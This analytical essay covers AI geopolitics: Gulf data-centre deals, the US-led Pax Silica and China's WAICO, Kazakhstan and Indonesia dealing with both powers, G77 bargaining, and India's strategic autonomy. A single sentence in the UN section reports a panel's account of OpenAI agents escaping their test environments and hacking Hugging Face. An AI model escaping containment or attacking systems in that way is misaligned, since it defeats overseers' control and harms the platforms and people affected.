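Leverage from data centres will probably fade sooner than leverage from oil did. In 1973 the whole industrial world needed Gulf oil, whereas a country that cuts power to its data centres stops only the computers it hosts. American companies can look for electricity in many countries, and new gas plants and grid connections in the United States might take three to five years, about as long as it took to bring the first large North Sea oil fields into production. The Gulf states also depend on their data-centre customers for chips, while oil producers never depended on motorists in this way.

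### A better place in the queue

The UAE has bought priority access to US AI, which is remarkable for a country that Washington suspected three years ago of passing technology to China. But that access is not secure, because Washington can still change the list of approved companies and block new models.

The arrangement is also tied to one administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that the royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) recounts that MGX then used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. A later president who shared Warren's suspicions could withdraw the July rule without a vote in Congress. G42's deadline next April will test the arrangement sooner. If Washington renews the approval without forcing the company to become American,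 the UAE's position is more secure than it appears.

Few other countries could copy the deal. Canada and the Nordic countries have clean power and cold air, which reduces the cost of cooling, and they are rich enough to invest alongside American companies. A poor country could offer a site but not the matching investment. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi should cost $30 billion. At that price, building one gigawatt at home and financing another in the United States would cost $60 billion, about half of Kenya's annual output. In 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal data centre in Kenya that they hoped would eventually reach 1 GW, equal to about 40% of the country's peak power demand.

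A poorer host can still copy the Gulf states' timing by asking for guarantees before construction starts, while the company still wants the site. Chatham House advises governments to write down access guarantees, and the conditions for suspending them, when they align with an AI power. For a country like Kenya, that could mean a reserved share of the computing capacity for its own hospitals and universities, and several months' notice before a cut-off.

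## Whether countries can deal with both the United States and China

The United Arab Emirates secured a place in the queue for American AI technology partly by giving up Chinese suppliers. Most governments would rather not choose between the United States and China, and many put off a similar choice for decades during the Cold War.

### What playing both sides earned in the Cold War

In 1961 the leaders of 25 countries met in Belgrade and founded the Non-Aligned Movement. Its members stayed out of both superpowers' military blocs but still sought money from the United States and the Soviet Union. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, one of the founders, had already shown how to seek it from both.

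Under Nasser, Egypt got what it wanted from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it went through a war in the process. In December 1955, three months after Egypt announced that it was buying weapons from the Soviet bloc, the United States and Britain offered about $70 million towards the first stage of a dam across the Nile at Aswan. Washington withdrew its offer the following July. Nasser then nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt. In 1958 Moscow agreed to lend Egypt about $100 million for the dam, and later lent more. Egypt also received large shipments of cheap American wheat until Washington cut them back in the mid-1960s.

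During the Cold War, siding with one camp could bring in more money than dealing with both. South Korea, on the front line, received roughly $6 billion in American economic aid between 1946 and 1978, almost as much as all of Africa. Cuba sided with the Soviet Union and depended on subsidised trade with it. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuba's economy shrank by about a third in three years.

In 2006, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker estimated how much more American aid a developing country received while it held one of the ten temporary, two-year seats on the UN Security Council. Aid rose by 59% on average, or about $16 million a year, and fell back after the country left. In years when the council mattered most, judged by newspaper coverage, the gain was about $45 million. These figures measure what a useful vote was worth to Washington, which might pay for one whether or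 not a rival was also offering aid.

Yemen held a seat on the UN Security Council in 1990, when the United States sought approval for war against Iraq, and it voted no. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States soon cut aid to Yemen. The Soviet Union, which might once have made up the loss, had voted with the United States.

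The end of the Cold War also helps explain why rich countries' aid fell in the 1990s. In a 2007 study of 17 donors, Anne Boschini and Anders Olofsgård found that aid budgets had tracked the Eastern bloc's military spending in the 1970s and 1980s but not in the 1990s. The remaining aid came with firmer conditions. Thad Dunning found in 2004 that aid to sub-Saharan Africa had a small positive effect on democracy, but only after the Cold War, when donors could credibly threaten to stop paying. Many Africans gained from their rulers' loss of bargaining power. Egypt kept receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid throughout, because its peace with Israel mattered to Washington whether or not Moscow was competing.

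Competition between two powers can also do a country more harm than dominance by one. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to influence foreign elections between 1946 and 2000. Their rivalry gave each a reason to replace foreign governments as well as to buy their support.

### The American offers

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to sort countries into three levels of access to advanced AI chips. Its "diffusion rule" let 18 close partners buy the chips almost freely, limited most other countries to about 50,000 each by 2027 unless they negotiated a higher limit, and shut out China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Poland, Israel and Singapore were in the middle group. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), another version of Leicht's essay on grand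 strategy, interprets the rule as an attempt to use export approvals to build alliances and shut the adversary out of markets.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and complained that it had treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. The same day, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export law. It later softened the wording. A week after the warning, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Ascend processors, and retracted the announcement the next day.

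In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an AI exports programme. Groups of American companies would sell foreign buyers a complete package of data centres, chips, models and applications, and federal agencies could support the sale with loans, guarantees or investment. One stated purpose was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

Pax Silica followed in December. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the seven founders. Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026, and ten more joined at a summit in June, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed for the EU. News reports in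 June gave totals from 22 to 24, while ITIF counts 25 by August.

A larger group of 35 countries has signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, committing to growth-friendly policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Neither text is legally binding.

In November 2026 a smaller group went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

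So far the group has little money of its own. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions how members will finance either. The fund would pay for about 8 megawatts of AI computing at the per-megawatt cost of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Membership can also be unpopular at home. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

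### The Chinese offers

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which stressed respect for national sovereignty and called for AI to be a public good that narrows the gap between rich and poor countries. China also had technology to sell, and Huawei and other Chinese companies had already built much of the telephone and data infrastructure in Africa and parts of Asia.

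Open-weight models later gave China something to offer every country at once. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, while American officials warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China's generosity partly reflects its weaker position. Leicht pointed out in his 2025 essay that China was behind in both compute and models, so it could not realistically run a restrictive export regime.

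Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed two weeks later, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman said on 9 November that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement and that WAICO had 38 founding members, but he did not name the 38th.

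WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists WAICO's priorities as training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. SESEC thinks it is still unclear whether members will shape WAICO's standards or simply adopt China's.

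The most specific promise so far is Xi's pledge of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This is a small number. If about 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each could send roughly eight people a year.

### What each side delivers

| | United States | China |
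|---|---|---|
| Price | Higher for most model use | Free weights; DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven tests |
| Quality | The best models and chips | Open models about three to six months behind; weaker chips |
| Conditions | Chip licences, security checks and growing pressure to avoid Chinese initiatives | No published demand that WAICO members avoid American technology |
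| Financing | Federal loans, guarantees and investment; a proposed $250 million fund | Investment by Chinese companies and 5,000 training places |
| Delivery | Data centres take years and depend on licences | Countries can download models at once, but still need chips to run them |

The two offers differ more than the table shows. A country can sensibly combine them by running a Chinese model, which is China's best product, on American chips, which are the hardest US product to replace. For many governments this is the cheapest way to get good AI, and it requires them to stay on reasonable terms with both suppliers.

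Washington can make it harder to deal with both countries through its November rule on remote access to chips. A host country can sign any agreement in Shanghai, but it may have to choose between Chinese tenants and American processors. The rule has legal force, unlike anything in the Pax Silica declaration.

China can also put pressure on other countries. It has used its control of critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war, and could use it against a country that joined an American campaign against Chinese companies. It cannot easily use its open models this way, because it cannot take back files that others have downloaded.

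### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China and has long kept ties with both and with the West. It has cheap electricity for data centres and large reserves of minerals that advanced chips require. In June 2026 its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

Kazakhstan's government wanted technology from both powers and a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. He also praised China's leadership in creating WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

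Kazakhstan's relationships with the United States and China both bring in money. ABC News reports that Kazakhstan signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data center valley", and that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. These figures don't show which partner is worth more, because the $10 billion is a maximum for one project over several years, while the $2.8 billion is one year's investment across all industries.

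In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and called joining Pax Silica a commitment, not a subscription. The draft did not mention China by name. It was undated, and Reuters could not find out when Washington would send it or whether officials would change the text first.

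There is no public confirmation that the letter was sent, but the State Department has since taken much the same position openly. In October it told the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. Under that wording, a country that signs an agreement in Shanghai and then does little could still be a trusted partner, and Washington can decide later what counts as substantive engagement.

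Kazakhstan was still in both groups in late October. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* describes it as the only country in both. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did Germany, the Netherlands or the EU, so its absence is weak evidence that it was punished. WAICO gained at least one member between early August and November, so the reported threat did not stop recruitment altogether. The threat's effect on countries considering a second membership is harder to see, because a government that quietly decided against joining would leave no public record.

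If Washington refused a chip licence for Kazakhstan's data center valley and cited the country's WAICO membership, that would be a real test of whether a country can deal with both powers. If Washington grants the licences and Kazakhstan also ratifies the WAICO agreement, other governments will probably conclude that Washington was bluffing.

### Indonesia spreads its ties

Indonesia has a similar policy, though it has joined only WAICO, as a founding member, and not Pax Silica. According to MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026), its government describes WAICO as a body for civilian AI. That description makes membership easier to defend in Washington. Indonesia joined BRICS, which includes China and Russia, in January 2025 while applying to join the OECD.

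Indonesia has something both the United States and China want. It mines more than half of the world's nickel, a metal used in batteries and steel, and Chinese companies own much of its refining industry. In a July 2025 trade framework, Indonesia agreed to lift restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States in return for a lower tariff. Microsoft has promised to invest $1.7 billion in Indonesian cloud and AI services, and China's Tencent has promised $500 million.

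Indonesia depends on American trade and chip licences, so it can attend Chinese meetings more easily than it could fill its data centres with Chinese processors. Kazakhstan took a greater risk by joining both groups, because it could lose its Pax Silica membership. Indonesia is not a member and still gets much of the same investment.

### Which models people use

Membership in an AI alliance or organization is a poor guide to what people in a country use. Singapore helped found the US-led Pax Silica but builds its national language model on Alibaba's Qwen. Indonesia helped found the Chinese-led WAICO, but the 2024 version of the Indonesian model Sahabat-AI is based on Google's Gemma.

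In January 2026 Microsoft published estimates of DeepSeek's share of chatbot use in 2025.

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Ethiopia, Niger, Uganda and Zimbabwe | 11–14% |

American companies do not officially offer their chatbots in Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so DeepSeek's high shares there mostly reflect the difficulty of getting American AI. In the four African countries, DeepSeek had a notable share of use, partly because it was free, but most use still went to other chatbots. Ethiopia later became a founding member of WAICO. Microsoft's estimates leave out models that people run on their own machines, and the company sells competing services.

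Chinese developers do better among people who build their own systems. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are weak evidence of dependence, because a downloaded model may be used in a national health service or never used. But they show that the Chinese alternative is credible enough for countries to use as a threat in bargaining.

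### What a second bidder is worth

As in an auction, a country can get more for its cooperation when there is a second bidder. Suppose the United States would give a country AI services and investment worth up to 10 units a year for its exclusive cooperation, and China would give up to 6. The United States can win by offering slightly more than 6. If China dropped out and the country could manage only 1 on its own, the United States would need to offer just over 1. What the country received would fall by about five-sixths, although its cooperation would be just as useful to the United States as before.

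The country would start getting worse offers well before China dropped out. If Chinese models fell so far behind that Beijing's best offer was worth 3, Washington could halve its own. A government that expects the American lead to grow therefore has reason to sign long contracts now, while the Chinese offer is still good. Washington might break those contracts, like any other promise, once it no longer needed its partners, so the country should ask for as much as possible in advance.

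A country that avoids an exclusive deal might do better still. If it could take 4 from the United States and 3 from China, its total of 7 would beat the slightly more than 6 it could get by choosing one. This is why Kazakhstan would resist an ultimatum even if it preferred the United States. Washington could raise its offer above 7, or it could threaten to withdraw the 4. The threat would require Washington to give up less, and it works if the country values the American 4 more than the Chinese 3. But if the threat sends the country to China, Washington loses the cooperation it wanted.

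The example assumes that both powers want what the country has. Kazakhstan has minerals and electricity, and Indonesia has nickel and more than 280 million people. Lesotho, another WAICO member, has far less to sell, and competition between the two powers does little for a country if neither would offer it much. During the Cold War, too, the largest sums went to states on the front line.

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that a technically capable state trusted by both superpowers could also gain influence by certifying AI systems or translating between the two powers' rules, because neither can easily verify the other's AI. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments, align with each power on selected issues, and mediate between competing standards. Tran also argues that staying outside both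 camps is harder than in the Cold War, because trade and technology now connect everyone. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet agreed to rely on a mutually trusted auditor for its most capable models. If one state became dominant, it would have less reason to let anyone inspect its systems.

### Could competing American companies take China's place?

If the United States became dominant, several American companies would probably still compete for foreign customers. The history of oil suggests that this competition could help small countries get better terms. In 1970 Libya ordered Occidental, an American company that relied heavily on Libyan oil, to cut production. Occidental asked the larger company Exxon for cheap replacement oil, but Exxon refused, so Occidental agreed to pay Libya more. The other companies in Libya soon had to do the same.

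Iran had failed in similar circumstances two decades earlier because the oil companies and their governments acted together, leaving it unable to exploit rivalry between the companies. When it nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the major companies refused to buy its oil, and output collapsed. In 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow its prime minister.

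In June, AI customers could replace Anthropic's suspended models with OpenAI's, but Washington then restricted OpenAI's next release too. A buyer can use several American suppliers to get a lower price, a local data centre or protection against one company's failure, but the same export officials regulate all of those suppliers.

American technology companies may still lobby US officials on behalf of their foreign customers. Nvidia attacked the diffusion rule on the day the Biden administration announced it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the rule would push countries short of American chips towards Chinese suppliers, and the next administration withdrew it. The withdrawal was a success for foreign buyers, but Smith's argument depended on Chinese suppliers being available. If the United States were dominant, the companies could complain only about lost sales.

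## Whether developing countries can act together

Lesotho has little to sell to the United States or China, but it belongs to the Group of 77 (G77), which developing countries formed in 1964. The G77 now has more than 130 of the UN's 193 members and, even without China, over half of the world's people. China is not a formal member but usually joins in the group's statements. If G77 countries bargained over AI together, they could offer their votes and approval, buy AI jointly, and set common rules for data and access to their markets. In return, they could demand computing power and training.

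Most forms of joint action by developing countries would put little pressure on a dominant state. General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding, and the United States can veto Security Council resolutions. A joint market would matter mainly to AI companies. Africa's 54 countries together produce about 2.5% of world output, slightly less than France, so losing access to them would hurt a company but have little effect on a government with AI dominance. Common data rules would also have limited influence, because companies redesign their products to stay in large markets but may leave small ones.

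The leading state would gain more from other countries' cooperation with limits on AI, because a single country with a hidden data centre could defeat an effort to stop the secret training of dangerous models.

### The New International Economic Order

The G77 last bargained on this scale in the 1970s. Oil exporters had just forced up the price of oil, and other developing countries hoped to do the same for copper, cocoa and their other exports. On 1 May 1974 the General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order, without a vote. The G77 wanted higher and steadier prices for raw materials, easier access to rich countries' markets, technology on better terms, more aid and more say in the IMF and World Bank. It also wanted recognition of its members' right to regulate and nationalise foreign companies. That December the Assembly passed a charter of states'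 economic rights by 120 votes to 6, with the United States, Britain and West Germany among those against.

The votes were easy to win because they didn't require rich countries to pay anything. The main practical proposal was a common fund to buy raw materials when prices fell and sell them when prices rose. UN trade officials suggested $6 billion, but in 1980 governments agreed on about $400 million, and the fund did not start until 1989. By then most of the commodity agreements it was supposed to support had failed or were failing.

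The G77 made some gains. Under the Lomé Convention of 1975, the European Community opened most of its market to 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and compensated them when their export earnings fell. In 1979 trade negotiators permanently allowed rich countries to charge lower tariffs on goods from developing countries, though each rich country still chose which goods to include and could later reverse that choice.

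The members failed to stay united mostly because their interests differed. High oil prices hurt the many members that imported oil, and the exporters gave some aid but did not cut the price. Higher copper prices would have helped Zambia and hurt copper buyers. The Lomé countries had reason to oppose tariff cuts for all, which would have removed their advantage over Latin America and Asia. At talks in Paris from 1975 to 1977, rich countries offered a $1 billion programme for the poorest countries but no general deal. When the debt crisis began in 1982, debtor governments negotiated with their creditors one at a time, and the campaign was effectively over.

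### What the UN has produced on AI

In Havana in September 2023, G77 leaders opposed technological monopolies and asked rich countries for technology and finance. The United States and China then both sought the group's support. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions, neither of which came with money. The United States led the first, in March, which had more than 120 co-sponsors (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). China led the second, in July, which was about helping developing countries build AI capacity and had more than 140 co-sponsors.

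The Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, over American objections. The majority got its way only because the panel's role is limited to advising. Even so, advice is useful to governments that have no AI laboratories. Guterres (2026), the UN secretary-general, said the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing". According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described in September how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

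The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers came. The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw growing agreement that countries need the capacity to build and govern AI as well as access to it, and that sustained investment is essential. Countries would find it much harder to agree on who should pay for that investment.

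In September, 128 of the 194 speakers in the UN General Assembly's general debate raised AI, up from five four years earlier. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). At the same meeting, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". The United States can therefore attend these meetings, and even sponsor resolutions, without accepting that the majority may set rules for it.

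### Money announced and money paid

| Fund | Announced | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion to start | Still a proposal in February 2026 |
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Largely on paper in January 2026 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative, for Africa | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Starting in five countries in October 2026 |

The UN's $3 billion figure comes from the secretary-general's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The money would help a first group of countries acquire basic computing, data and skills and adopt a national AI strategy within two to four years. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for the money at the Delhi AI summit, where 86 countries then signed a declaration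 with no concrete commitments.

Three billion dollars is less than five American companies together expect to spend on capital projects every two days in 2026. Split evenly among the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable, it would give each about $33 million, enough for roughly one megawatt of AI computing at Abu Dhabi prices. That could start a national programme but would not give any of these countries bargaining power.

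The report also suggests that technology platforms could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion a year would require donations on $2 trillion of transactions. The donations would be voluntary, so the companies that developing countries want to bargain with would decide how much to give.

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, with agriculture, health, education and climate among its priorities. At a summit in Kigali the following April, 52 countries signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). They promised common data rules and affordable computing, and proposed a $60 billion fund of public, private and philanthropic money. Nine months later, the fund had no binding formula for contributions and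 no public timetable. The sum is about 2% of Africa's annual output, and more than 20 African governments are in debt distress or close to it, so most of the money would have to come from outside Africa.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the third fund in February 2026 and hope it will help create 40 million jobs, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). That works out at $250 a job, so the plan must depend on much more investment from others. But this fund is further along than the others. Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026) reports that work is starting in five countries.

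### What BRICS can agree on

BRICS is smaller and richer than the G77, and its members include China, India, Russia and Brazil. In July 2025 its leaders published a statement on AI that called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to make its own rules. They asked for easier access to AI and its "critical components", and warned that advanced AI in a few hands could create "new forms of technological dependence". The statement covers only civilian AI and commits no money.

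BRICS found it harder to agree in 2026. In May its foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement because of the Iran war (Backer (2026), *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*). India, as chair, issued its own text, which committed members to carrying out the 2025 AI statement (NDTV (2026)). In September the leaders adopted a declaration after negotiating over differences between Iran and the UAE (Business Standard (2026), *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus*). They recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth (Zhang (2026), *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). Iranian attacks had damaged data centres in the UAE six months earlier, so the two countries are unlikely to pool their computing.

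### Different needs and different patrons

"Access to compute" means different things to different members of the G77. Approved companies in the UAE, which is a member, no longer need licences for Nvidia's best chips, while companies in Indonesia and Malaysia do. In much of Africa the first problem is electricity, since about 600 million people still lack a reliable supply. Even within Africa, four countries (Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt) received more than 83% of the money invested in African AI start-ups in early 2025.

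Their alignments also differ. Singapore, Qatar, the UAE, India and Argentina are G77 members that have joined the American-led Pax Silica, while Ethiopia, Vietnam and Indonesia have signed up to China's WAICO. China usually speaks alongside the group but also wants to be its supplier.

Governments also disagree about the dangers of AI. One that fears losing control of AI might welcome strict international limits on chips, while another would see those limits as a way to keep its country poor. The BRICS leaders wanted to stop technical standards from shutting developing countries out of the market, but Kenya and Nigeria are drafting demanding rules of their own. Any agreement that all these governments can sign will probably call for investment and skills but set few specific obligations.

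### How a leader can split a group

Suppose the leading state wants data centre sites in three countries, and ten countries could provide them. The ten agree that none of them will make a deal until the leader gives each of them AI services worth 6, or 60 in total. The leader instead offers services worth 8 to each of three countries. Those three do better by accepting than by keeping to the agreement, the leader provides services worth only 24, and the other seven countries get nothing.

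The leader may be able to pay even less. It could offer 2 to each of the first three countries to sign. A country that trusts the others will refuse, because it expects 6. But if it thinks three others are about to sign, it expects nothing from waiting and should rush to take the 2. This fear alone could reduce the leader's total payment from 60 to 6. In 1991 the economists Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley showed that a monopolist can exploit the same fear to get customers to sign exclusive contracts and keep a competitor out.

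The group has some defences. If the leader offers three members 8 each, the other seven could match the offer by giving each of the three 2 from their own shares. This would cost the seven 6 and save them 42, although the leader could then bid higher and the seven would need a way to make the payments. Splitting the group also fails if the leader needs all ten countries, because any one of them can then block the plan by refusing. A group is therefore strongest where the rules require unanimity, or where a single gap, such as a hidden data centre, could ruin the leader's plan.

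The UAE's separate deal already resembles the first version of the example. Now that its companies can get chips, it has less reason to press Washington to relax the rules for everyone else, much as the Lomé countries had little reason to want tariff cuts for all.

### How HIV medicines became cheap

The best argument for collective action comes from medicine. In 2000 a year of combination treatment for HIV cost more than $10,000, far more than most patients in Africa could afford. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the drugs to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. It could do so because Indian law did not then recognise patents on medicines themselves. Two months later, after protests around the world, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that would allow cheaper medicines. Brazil won discounts by threatening to make patented drugs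 itself.

African governments, with Brazil and India, took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In November 2001 the WTO's members declared that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health, and confirmed that a government could license a medicine's production without the patent owner's consent. Rich countries wanted to start a new round of trade talks, which required every member's agreement, so offering concessions to a few governments would not have been enough. They were also in an awkward position because a month earlier, during the anthrax attacks, the United States had threatened to override a patent on an antibiotic.

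Large buyers then pushed prices down further by combining many countries' orders. By 2023 the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria was paying less than $45 a year for standard HIV treatment, under 1% of the price in 2000. More than 30 million people now take HIV drugs.

Donors paid for much of this, but they did not always deliver what they promised. The United States pledged $6 billion to the Global Fund for 2023–25 but had contributed only $3.12 billion when Think Global Health reported on the next US pledge. By November 2025 the Global Fund had raised $11.4 billion of its $18 billion target, with several large donors still to pledge, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* (2025).

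Open-weight models could give developing countries the kind of bargaining power over AI prices that Indian generics gave them over medicine prices. A group of health ministries could threaten to use an open model unless an American company cut its price, and could share the cost of adapting the open model to their languages. But Cipla's generic pills worked as well as the originals, while open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Chips are harder to bargain over because nobody can yet copy Nvidia's best ones and because they are scarce. Drug companies gave up little by selling cheaply in Africa, where they had few paying customers, but a chip company that sells a processor there has one fewer to sell elsewhere. Joint purchasing is therefore more promising for models than for chips, though it would be much less effective if one state became so dominant that open models were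 no longer good enough.

Smaller groups with one clear purpose may be better able to act together than the G77. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* recommends flexible coalitions built around particular issues instead of rigid blocs. iAfrica reports that East African ministers have proposed a regional AI fund. A few neighbouring countries could more easily agree on what to buy and notice if one of them made a private deal.

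### What would show bargaining power

Speeches and co-sponsors are weak evidence that developing countries can act together, because the G77 had plenty of both in 1974. A joint contract would be much stronger evidence if it gave every member a lower price, or more reserved computing, than the strongest member could get alone. Other strong evidence would be a company changing its product to comply with common African data rules instead of leaving the market, or the United States relaxing chip licensing for a whole regional group. The most convincing sign would be a government turning down a better deal for itself because accepting it would break up the group.

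Governments could begin by publishing what they pay for AI, since few finance ministries today can tell whether a company is charging them more than their neighbours. Médecins Sans Frontières made this comparison possible for health ministries buying HIV drugs when it started publishing price comparisons in 2001.

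## How India applies strategic autonomy to AI

India belongs to the G77, but with 1.4 billion people and an economy of about $4 trillion, it can also bargain alone. Its governments call their doctrine strategic autonomy, which means working with several powers without committing the country to any of them. In 2026 India joined the American-led Pax Silica, hosted a BRICS summit attended by China and Russia, and stayed out of China's WAICO. Observers disagree about whether this is still autonomy or whether India is siding with the United States without saying so.

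### From non-alignment to many partners

Jawaharlal Nehru, who became India's first prime minister, said in a September 1946 broadcast that India would keep away from "the power politics of groups". India still took help from all sides. In the 1950s the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain each helped it build a steelworks, and the United States sent wheat. In 1962, when India was losing a border war with China, Nehru asked President Kennedy for fighter squadrons.

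India came closest to an alliance in 1971. It was heading for war with Pakistan, which had just helped the American official Henry Kissinger make a secret trip to Beijing. In August India and the Soviet Union signed a twenty-year treaty, promising to consult at once if either was attacked or threatened. When war came in December, the Soviet Union vetoed UN demands for a ceasefire while India won. In the treaty, the Soviet Union affirmed that it respected India's non-alignment, and India gave it no bases. But India came to rely on Soviet weapons, and in January 1980 it abstained when the General Assembly deplored the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

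Since the Soviet collapse, India has spread its ties more widely. It buys Russian missiles, French fighters and American transport aircraft, and belongs to both BRICS and the Quad, a group with the United States, Japan and Australia. But in August 2025 President Trump raised the tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it as punishment for buying Russian oil. On 2 February 2026 he announced a deal that cut the tariff to 18% and said India would stop buying it. India joined Pax Silica eighteen days later.

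### What holding out earned in nuclear technology

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regarded as discriminatory. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device and called it a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its help with India's nuclear program, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel for two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. India found replacement fuel in France, and later in China and Russia, but it could not replace everything it had lost. The government had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000.

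India tested five more devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. The United States cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, and Japan suspended new aid. India raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad, and its economy kept growing. The United States lifted most of its remaining sanctions in September 2001, although India had not signed the test ban treaty that American negotiators wanted.

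The biggest concession came in 2008, when the United States persuaded the other nuclear exporters to exempt India from their rules. India could now buy uranium and reactors for civilian use without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, it opened 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection and promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing. It kept the other eight reactors and its weapons closed to inspectors.

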